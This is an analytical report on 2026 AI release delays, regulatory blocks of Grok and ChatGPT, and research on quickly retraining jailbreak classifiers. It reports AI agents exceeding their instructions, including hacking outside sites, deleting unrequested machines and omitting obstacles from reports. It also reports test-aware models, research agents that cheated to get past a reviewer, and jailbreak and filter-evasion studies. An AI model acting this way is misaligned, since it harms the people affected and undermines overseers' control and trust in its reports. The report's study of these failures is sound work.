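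CAISI oversees the group that does this work, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). TRAINS draws on several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the government designed it to respond quickly. Its tests cover hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons. As of May, it had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use, and the administration had not disclosed the details of the agreements or what controls might follow a bad result.

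The agreements allowed officials to examine each of the later models before its public release. Outsiders cannot tell from the agreements how long any examination lasted or whether a launch waited for it, and CAISI's public reports are reportedly on hold. A developer can name its government testers in a system card, but to measure a delay, outsiders would need to know when officials received the model and when the company was otherwise ready to release it.

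*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues that compulsory tests before release would slow American developers and put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. Both effects would be small if the tests ran alongside the developers' own.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

From July, developers also had to deal with harm their own agents caused during testing. Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed that month, and briefly paused its in-house tests too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that the company also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI had already disclosed a pause of its own.

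Pausing evaluations prevents another accident for the moment, but it also delays the evidence a company needs to decide whether a model is safe to release.

In late September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that some agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI gave no date, and it alone would decide when it had met this condition.

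On 28 September, the week after the training pause began, OpenAI said it was also holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI had described the same trait in GPT-5.6. In one internal case from the preview card, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it chose three others without asking, shut down active processes and removed working files. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions of this kind more often than GPT-5.5, but that the absolute rate was low. The company released the model in July, after a delay that officials had sought because of the model's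 hacking ability.

By September, OpenAI considered a model's persistence reason enough to stop a launch, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. That model may have behaved worse than GPT-5.6, or OpenAI may have become less tolerant after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Either way, OpenAI was concerned about the model's own behavior, while the government's concern about GPT-5.6 was misuse by outsiders.

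OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, five to nine weeks after announcing the delay. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), it reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, the kind of improvement the delay was meant to allow. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file.

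These results do not show how much OpenAI gained from the delay, because OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with the version it had held back. According to the system card, which thezvi quoted in November, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, so its better conduct in tests may not carry over fully to ordinary use.

The repair was probably slower work than Anthropic's new classifier in June, because persistence is a tendency of the main model, and changing it usually means training that model further. A developer can still reduce some symptoms quickly. OpenAI substantially cut the omissions in Codex, its coding tool, by adding instructions to the tool.

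### What Anthropic delayed in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed some of its own work. News reports differed on what was delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases. CyberScoop reported a six-week delay to the public release of the latest model.

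Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, moving the start from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Release was also affected, but the six weeks apply only to training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

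In a separate passage that CyberScoop quotes, Amodei said that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which delayed some launches. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In that passage, Amodei did not name the models or say how long either delay lasted. The pause may have delayed Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

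The pause in releases is the most useful of these decisions for judging how fast developers can fix safeguards. In June Anthropic trained a classifier against one reported technique in at most 18 days. In the autumn it found that its classifiers did not meet the standard it wanted for more capable models, and it postponed several launches. Making a whole set of classifiers good enough for a stronger model is a much broader job than blocking one technique, and it probably takes more than a few days, since Anthropic delayed launches for it.

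The pretraining delay is much harder to compare with a delayed release. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the models already on sale. The next model might reach the public six weeks later than planned, but Anthropic could recover some of the time in later stages, or lose more. The company could also extend the pause if it had not made enough progress by January.

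Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By this measure, OpenAI would have lost less than a third as much time in the 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its general release. The comparison is rough because a developer that starts training late still earns money from its existing models, while one that cannot sell a finished model loses revenue at once.

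Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public 11 days earlier, but it suggests that a developer can announce a delay of this kind without an immediate fall in its share price.

Anthropic also reassigned staff, though no government order required it to. In recent months it had transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

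Anthropic was under other kinds of pressure, however. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. In response to that concern, Anthropic agreed to try waiting 14 days before it uses a much stronger model for this purpose. The company will judge its own progress in January, but evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have access to its models similar to that of employees.

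### The delays side by side

| Case in 2026 | Who sought the delay | What had to wait | Length | Main reason given | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, spring | White House | Access for 70 more organisations | Probably a few weeks | National security and scarce computing power | The reasons given required no change |
| GPT-5.6, June to July | Two White House offices | General release | 13 days | Hacking ability | OpenAI fixed jailbreaks before release, but some of that work may predate the delay |
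| Anthropic's unreleased models, summer | Anthropic | Some training and hacking tests | Several weeks for training | Unauthorised actions by agents | Anthropic described changes on 1 September |
| OpenAI's most advanced models, September | OpenAI | Training | No end date when announced | Agents exceeded their instructions | OpenAI made new safeguards a condition of resuming |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Release | Five to nine weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra | Persistence and unauthorised behaviour | GPT-6.2 had mixed results compared with GPT-6 |
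| New Claude models, autumn | Anthropic | Some general releases | Not stated | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | Anthropic made better classifiers a condition of release |
| One Claude model, autumn | Anthropic | Full use by staff | Not stated | Testing still under way | Anthropic strengthened monitoring and controls |
| Next Claude model, November | Anthropic | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Alignment and security of the weights | Work due to continue until January |

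Developers who delayed releases usually named a safeguard or behaviour that they wanted to improve, while the officials who limited GPT-5.6 were reacting to what the model could do. But this is not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't establish that the developers' delays were longer or did more for safety. Any difference may have little to do with who sought the delay.

The problems take different amounts of time to fix. Retraining a classifier is probably quicker than correcting an agent's persistence, and protecting weights from theft depends on computer security and staff access. If developers' delays were longer, that may be because their problems took longer to fix. The models also differed in ability, and by September the companies had seen what their agents could do in real computer systems.

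Developers that chose to wait were still subject to government influence. In May, sources at leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps". In June, they saw the government take a competitor's model off the market. The day before industry executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. If the June order made companies more cautious, it deserves some credit for the autumn's safety work, but a table that sorts delays by who sought them does not show this.

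The public cases are probably not typical either. A developer can delay a launch by three weeks without telling anyone, so the known delays are those that companies chose to announce or reporters discovered. For example, the *Wall Street Journal* was the first to report the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra.

A fairer test would compare two similar models from the same company, where officials had asked the company to restrict only one. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are the closest to such a pair, because OpenAI built both and they went on sale within months of each other. But GPT-5.6 was more capable, and OpenAI tested its safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the government's request.

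## Interventions outside the United States

Other governments have also cut off AI services. The Grok case of January 2026 has the most useful public record, because reporters and researchers kept testing the chatbot after its developer announced a fix.

### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, works inside Musk's social network X. In December 2025 xAI let it edit images. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why abuse spread so fast. Someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person used to need a special tool, a source photograph, a private place to make the image and another place to publish it, but on X they needed only one public reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign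 group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images within weeks, some of them of children.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | News reports describe a flood of complaints |
| 9 January | xAI limits Grok's image tools on X to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | The British media regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation of X |
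| 14 January | X says it has stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation of X |
| 1 February | Indonesia announces a conditional return |

The developer knew about the problem by 3 January at the latest. On that day Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from Grok's own account about "lapses in safeguards" that needed urgent repair. (A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its company is doing, but the complaints were public.)

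The restriction of 9 January only limited access to Grok's image generation. According to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), people could still make pictures for free in the separate Grok app. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents for the argument that the paywall made money from the feature without addressing the risk. The Indonesian block came a day after the restriction, so it cannot have caused it.

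The restriction of 14 January applied to paying users too. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also promised to block such images entirely in places where they are illegal. Both steps came 11 days after the complaints became news, four days after Indonesia blocked Grok and three days after Malaysia did. Official pressure very probably sped them up, but the dates do not show which authorities were responsible. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* credits European regulators with making the company go beyond the paywall, although the only two governments that had blocked Grok were those of Indonesia and Malaysia.

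### Tests of the January restrictions

After the announcement, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade someone.

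On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%, down from 82% in the first round. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the two rounds, and xAI did not answer its questions.

The reporters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused them all. Other developers already had safeguards that worked on these requests, so xAI did not have to wait for research.

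X's restriction worked better on Grok's public account, which Reuters found no longer produced the same flood of images. But *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the non-profit AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations on 19 January and found that users could get round the restriction by using Grok's website or Grok Imagine, its image and video tool. The restriction looks more like a filter on one product than a change to the underlying model, because retraining the model to refuse should have produced refusals wherever people used it.

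Even on X, Grok continued to make sexualised images after the restriction. Fontana and colleagues sampled about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and examined the 50,041 that included a Grok-made image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised images that a user had asked for, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding 57 cases in which users appeared to be asking for pictures of themselves lowers the figure to 2.94%. There is no comparable figure from before 14 January, so the study does not measure how much the restriction reduced the problem.

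The requests that succeeded were often gradual. Users asked for more revealing clothes in about 60% of the confirmed conversations and for the removal of clothing or more nudity in 42%. They specifically asked for swimwear in only 5%, although "put her in a bikini" had been a notorious request in January. A filter aimed at the best-known wording would produce a pattern like this, but swimwear may never have been a large share of requests.

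Nine of the 839 users involved made a fifth of the requests, and the 170 who made more than one request made over half. Suspending their accounts would not have required training or a new filter.

### What officials checked

Malaysia's communications regulator had received 17 complaints about Grok, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). Its officials met X's representatives on 21 January and lifted its block on Grok two days later. The regulator said it did so because X "has confirmed" that the required measures were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The following week, Reuters reporters outside Malaysia still got sexualised images from Grok in two-thirds of their attempts. X may have applied stricter blocking in Malaysia, so these results do not prove that its assurance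 was false.

Indonesia let Grok reopen on the basis of a letter from X, which promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for responding to incidents. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes a senior official, Alexander Sabar, as calling the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". The ministry said it would keep checking the measures and would block Grok again if it found violations. Verification was therefore due to happen after users regained access, whereas in the Fable 5 case CAISI tested the new classifier before the model returned.

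The Philippines also blocked Grok and later restored access. xAI told the government that it would modify the chatbot for the local market and exclude pornography completely, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot*. A developer can make that sort of change with a filter based on the user's location, leaving the model unchanged in other countries.

If X's announcement of 14 January counts as the fix, Malaysians regained access nine days later and Indonesians 18 days later. Most of each outage came after the announced fix, as in the hypothetical 18-day outage in which the official decision took longest. In these two cases, however, promises were made during the extra days, and journalists and academics ran the independent tests.

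Britain and the European Union left Grok online and investigated. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) covers X's duties under the Online Safety Act to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children. Ofcom found that some users who had not proved their age could still reach pornography on X. The company changed its systems, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). By then it was 14 October, nine months after the case opened, and Ofcom was only beginning to decide whether X had broken the law.

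Ofcom's powers also did not cover one of the routes AI Forensics had identified. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act does not cover making images in the standalone Grok service, so Ofcom could not investigate it for producing illegal ones. British law lagged behind the technology on this point because Parliament had written the Act mainly for services on which people share content with each other.

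The European Commission was more sceptical of X's fixes than the Asian regulators were, and an official told reporters in January that the Commission was not convinced by them. Its case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

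Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed December's ban on "nudification" tools and thinks vigorous enforcement of existing law might have been better. On her reading, the relevant duty was already in force when xAI added image editing, and the delay was in enforcing it. When she wrote on 3 December, the Commission had still not decided the case it had opened more than ten months earlier. The ban may still help, because it covers the practice explicitly and so leaves less room for dispute.

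### Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023

Italy had tried a faster method three years earlier. Its data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data while it investigated a possible data breach, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

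On 11 April the authority told OpenAI what it had to do by 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April (Fortune, 2023), 29 days after the case began and 17 days after the authority set its conditions. Unlike Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI knew the requirements and the deadline, and it finished two days early.

OpenAI gave people, including those who did not use ChatGPT, more information about its use of their data and made it easier for them to exercise their rights, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). These changes were fairly easy to make quickly because they involved notices, forms and procedures around the model. OpenAI did not have to retrain the model or remove anyone's data from what it had already learned.

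The Garante checked what OpenAI had done mainly through a note in which the company explained how it had complied, which left the harder questions unresolved. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024), it found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not provided a way to verify users' ages.

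The Court of Rome suspended the fine against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, almost three years after the original order. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the judges decided only that the authority lacked jurisdiction and never considered whether OpenAI had broken the rules. No court has therefore settled whether the authority was right about the training data. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the fine as the only one European privacy regulators had imposed over generative AI.

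The three blocks with the clearest dates compare as follows.

| Block | Days from action to announced change | Days from action to restored access | What changed | What officials relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | 3 | 12 | Filters and access limits | X's confirmation after a meeting |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | 4 | 22 | Filters and access limits | X's written plan, with checks to follow |
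| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | At most 29 | 29 | Notices and users' rights | OpenAI's account of how it met published conditions |

All three blocks led to a change within a month, but no developer announced that it had retrained the main model. The blocks are good evidence that a company can add a rule or a form in days when it could lose access to a market, but little evidence of how quickly it could make the model itself safer.

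### Filing before launch in China

Because China's filing rule applies before launch, the closest equivalent to a public outage is the gap between a company's first demonstration of a service and its public opening. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. Several other Chinese companies opened theirs the same day, which suggests they had been waiting for clearance.

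The five months between Baidu's two dates include the wait for the final rules, which the government published only in July, and a period when Baidu was still testing the chatbot with a limited group, so they don't show how long the filing took. A company that files today also knows the numerical pass marks in advance, which Baidu did not.

The filing requirement did not visibly delay the most prominent Chinese release of early 2025. DeepSeek added its reasoning model R1 to its app on 20 January 2025, the day it published the weights. It already offered a chatbot, and adding a model to an existing service may be easier than launching a new one. A developer that publishes its weights can also reach foreign users, whom the Interim Measures do not cover, without waiting to open a service in China.

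To pass, providers use both quick filters and deeper changes. The 2024 standard calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords as well as the banks of test questions, and a company can lengthen a keyword list in an afternoon. Users saw DeepSeek's app, which had a filter of this general kind, begin to answer a politically sensitive question and then erase the answer. But copies of R1 that people ran on their own computers, without the app's filter, also refused many such questions or gave the official line, so DeepSeek must have trained some of the restrictions into the model.

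This makes China an exception to the pattern in the table above, though more for political content than for hacking or weapons. Developers that learn of an objection after launch are under pressure to add a filter, but they can build the required behaviour into a model if they know the test before training it.

### Launches withheld from the European Union

Some companies have held AI products back from Europe before any regulator blocked them. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after the Irish Data Protection Commission said it had not received enough information about privacy. Bard launched there on 13 July, nearly four months after its American and British launch. By then Google had given users more information and more control over their data. As in Italy, these were changes to the service around the model. Google also agreed to report back to the regulator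 three months after the launch.

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from Europe because regulation there was too unpredictable. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features that summer and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It brought them to European iPhones the following spring.

The Bard delay is fair evidence of official influence, since a regulator had raised a specific objection. The Meta and Apple cases are weaker evidence because both companies wanted Europe to loosen its rules, which gave them a reason to blame the law for decisions that may also have had commercial causes. All three disputes were about privacy or competition, and a company could have resolved any of them without making its model harder to misuse.

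### The Commission's planned investigations

The most direct European test of frontier developers, which had barely begun by December 2026, concerns the Hugging Face break-in and three Anthropic incidents in which Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked outside organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented this as the first enforcement test of the AI Act's rules.

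The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January.

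Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such tests, so its research exemption may still defeat the case (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

So far the Commission has not blocked or delayed any model over these incidents. Its requests cannot have caused the earliest fixes, because Anthropic described changes on 1 September, weeks before the Commission sent them. The inquiry could still establish whether those changes were adequate. The Malaysian and Indonesian governments did not test whether the changes to Grok were adequate before they let it return.

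## Experiments on retraining safeguards quickly

Grok and Fable 5 both returned to service without a public record of how much work the repairs took. In an experiment, researchers can control how many examples of an attack the defender sees and how long training may run. They can also hold back variants of the attack to test whether the repair stops more than the reported case.

### Updating a classifier from one example

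In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing a handful of successful ones, rather than trying to build an unbreakable safeguard.

The team used each of six published jailbreak strategies to generate three sets of attacks. One set supplied examples for the update, another tested the defence against the same strategy, and the last tested it against an altered version that the defender had not seen. Each set covered different harmful requests, so a classifier could not do well by memorising topics. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2, a classifier that screens incoming prompts.

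Because one example is far too little to train on, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind it and write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless prompts from real ChatGPT users. After a single example of each strategy, the success rate fell by 99.6% for familiar attacks and 93.6% for altered ones, averaged over the three models.

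When the researchers repeated the original examples in the training data, about 12% of all the test attacks still got through, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 imitations per strategy. Using a stronger model to write the imitations helped less, and not consistently. A developer that can generate good imitations itself may therefore not need to wait for more than one confirmed report.

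The team also tried four other defences. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules to filter out the attack. Rules written after one example cut familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered attacks than the retrained classifier did. The difference between familiar and altered attacks matters when judging developers' own figures. Anthropic's claim that its June classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases corresponds to the result on familiar attacks, and the company gave no figure for altered versions.

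Retraining added few refusals of harmless prompts, partly because Peng and colleagues set the blocking threshold to hold the refusal rate steady. The harmless prompts for training and testing also came from the same collection, which Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen, and the researchers acknowledge that this explains part of the result.

"Rapid" in this experiment means that retraining needs few examples; the benchmark does not measure time. The benchmark also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which in practice may take longer than the retraining. The researchers think rapid response works best against misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer has time to step in. They warn against relying on it alone where one answer could cause serious harm. Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against people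 who can adapt to them.

### Anthropic's classifiers against human attackers

Anthropic has used a bounty programme to test its classifiers against people who could adapt their attacks. Sharma and colleagues built the 2025 system so that the company could respond to new threats by revising the classifiers' constitution and generating new training data. The system blocked most fixed attacks and caused few extra refusals, but it increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23%.

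Cunningham and colleagues had people attack a system of that generation. The attackers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk flaws. A flaw counted as high-risk if it let attackers get answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

The team responded with a redesign as well as new training. The older system checked the user's prompt and the model's answer separately. The first new version checked them together, which made it harder to evade but took about 50% more compute. The next version added a small classifier that screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a better one. The last version added linear probes, which calculate a score from numbers the main model already produces as it writes.

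| System | High-risk flaws per million attack queries | Running cost (2025 generation = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 generation | 18.7 | 1 |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| Two stages | 8.8 | About 0.28 |
| Two stages with probes | Lowest of the four | About 0.04 |

The fall in flaws is less certain than the fall in cost. Attackers found only two high-risk flaws in 226,000 queries to the first redesign. Even if the redesign were as easy to break as the older system, a result at least this good would occur about one time in four. The systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt this affected the comparison much.

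In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. This is a strong result, but it depends partly on who was attacking. Participants in the bounty programme also found no such jailbreak for the two-stage system without probes, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

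The redesign may matter more than the scores for the claim about days and months. The papers on the two generations came out a year apart. Publication dates are a poor measure of working time, but the gap suggests that while retraining a classifier may be quick, discovering that it needs to use different information may take longer. A developer can't tell from the first report of a jailbreak which of these the fix will require.

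### Why cheaper classifiers can be quicker to update

The table shows savings in the cost of running a classifier, but a system that is cheap to run is not always cheap to train. Linear probes are probably cheap to run and to train. A probe learns only a set of weights for the main model's internal activations, so a developer can train one without adjusting a second language model.

Low running costs also make it easier to test a new classifier on live traffic before letting it block anything. During the test, the developer has to run the old and new classifiers together, which with the 2025 system would have meant spending another 23% of the model's running cost. If the older system in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison had the same overhead, the final version would add less than 1%. With overhead that low, a developer could test several candidates at once instead of one after another.

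Using two stages gives the developer another quick way to respond to a newly reported attack. The first classifier does not refuse anything itself, so the developer can set it to flag more traffic for the second classifier without directly blocking more users. The immediate drawback is extra computing, because the second classifier has to check more traffic. Flagging more traffic helps only if the second classifier can detect the new attack; otherwise, the developer still has to retrain it.

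Probes may speed up repairs to a model already released but add work to every launch, because a developer must retrain them for each new main model.

### Changing the rules without retraining

Some rule changes need no retraining, such as those for gpt-oss-safeguard, the pair of policy-reading models that OpenAI described in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that such a change takes "hours, not weeks".

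A model that reads a written policy can classify content about as well as much larger general models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on two public collections of messages using the F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses violations or raises false alarms. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger version scored 82.9% and 79.3%, about two and a half points better than the general model OpenAI built it from. GPT-5 in reasoning mode scored 79.8% and 81.0%. Maginative reported that accuracy was much lower on an internal OpenAI test involving several policies, at 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard and 43.2% for GPT-5.

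None of these scores measures how well the model follows a rule that has just changed. To measure that, a researcher would edit a policy, test the model on cases that fall on either side of the changed rule, and check that its other decisions stayed the same. A developer has to run similar tests before relying on an edit, because the new wording may miss some prohibited requests or block harmless ones that resemble them. Models that read a written policy therefore save the time needed for retraining, but developers still need time to verify the fix.

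OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its policy-reading models, which can be slow and need a lot of computing. It recommended the models when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier and can wait for the label. The first days after someone reports a new jailbreak fit that description quite well. A developer could edit the policy immediately, then train a faster classifier as it collects or generates examples.

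### AI agents that repair the model itself

All these methods change a classifier around the main model. Changing the main model's behavior is usually harder. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could speed up that work. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). The agents tried to repair small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

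For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see and build on one another's results, but not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

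The scoring favoured methods that improved every benchmark. For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers calculated the percentage of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that training had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closed 50% of one gap and 8% of the other would score 20% (the square root of 0.5 × 0.08), compared with an ordinary average of 29%.

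For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised for. The benefit carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A company that hurries to fix one reported failure, and tests only for that failure, runs a similar risk.

The repairs were also partial. The complete agent system closed 23% of the sycophancy gap in one comparison and 29% in another.

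The team compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had a large advantage because they could revise their methods after seeing scores and the people could not. Picking the best of about 150 scored attempts also inflates the result, since some attempts do well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

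In a smaller test on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% in a simulated audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to retraining a frontier model in days. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the agent had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, which probably makes the retrained model look closer to the released one than it was.

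### Failures without a good test

The agents could work quickly because people had already defined each failure and found reliable ways to measure it. A new failure requires that work first. Some failures have no benchmark because they were too rare or too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so an agent has no score to improve.

Slow experiments are another obstacle. Five agents tested about 150 methods in two days because each trial took only half an hour of training and a quick test. If the failure appeared only during long tasks and each trial took two days, they would test only five methods. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a problem closer to this kind, an agent's excessive persistence in completing tasks. Chen and colleagues worry that safety work could fall behind capability work because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

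The researchers did not test whether the repairs survived extensive further training on other tasks, so even a repair that scored well may not last. They checked three kinds of general ability, so a method could have harmed an ability they did not test.

The researchers also found that the agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

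The more serious problem arises when nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks that people cannot reliably judge. Automated research on such tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. The developer would then release a model it wrongly believed it had fixed. Benchmarks reduce this danger for the ten failures in Chen and colleagues' study, so it makes sense to start with those failures but not to expect other failures to be fixed as quickly.

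### Google's accidental penalty

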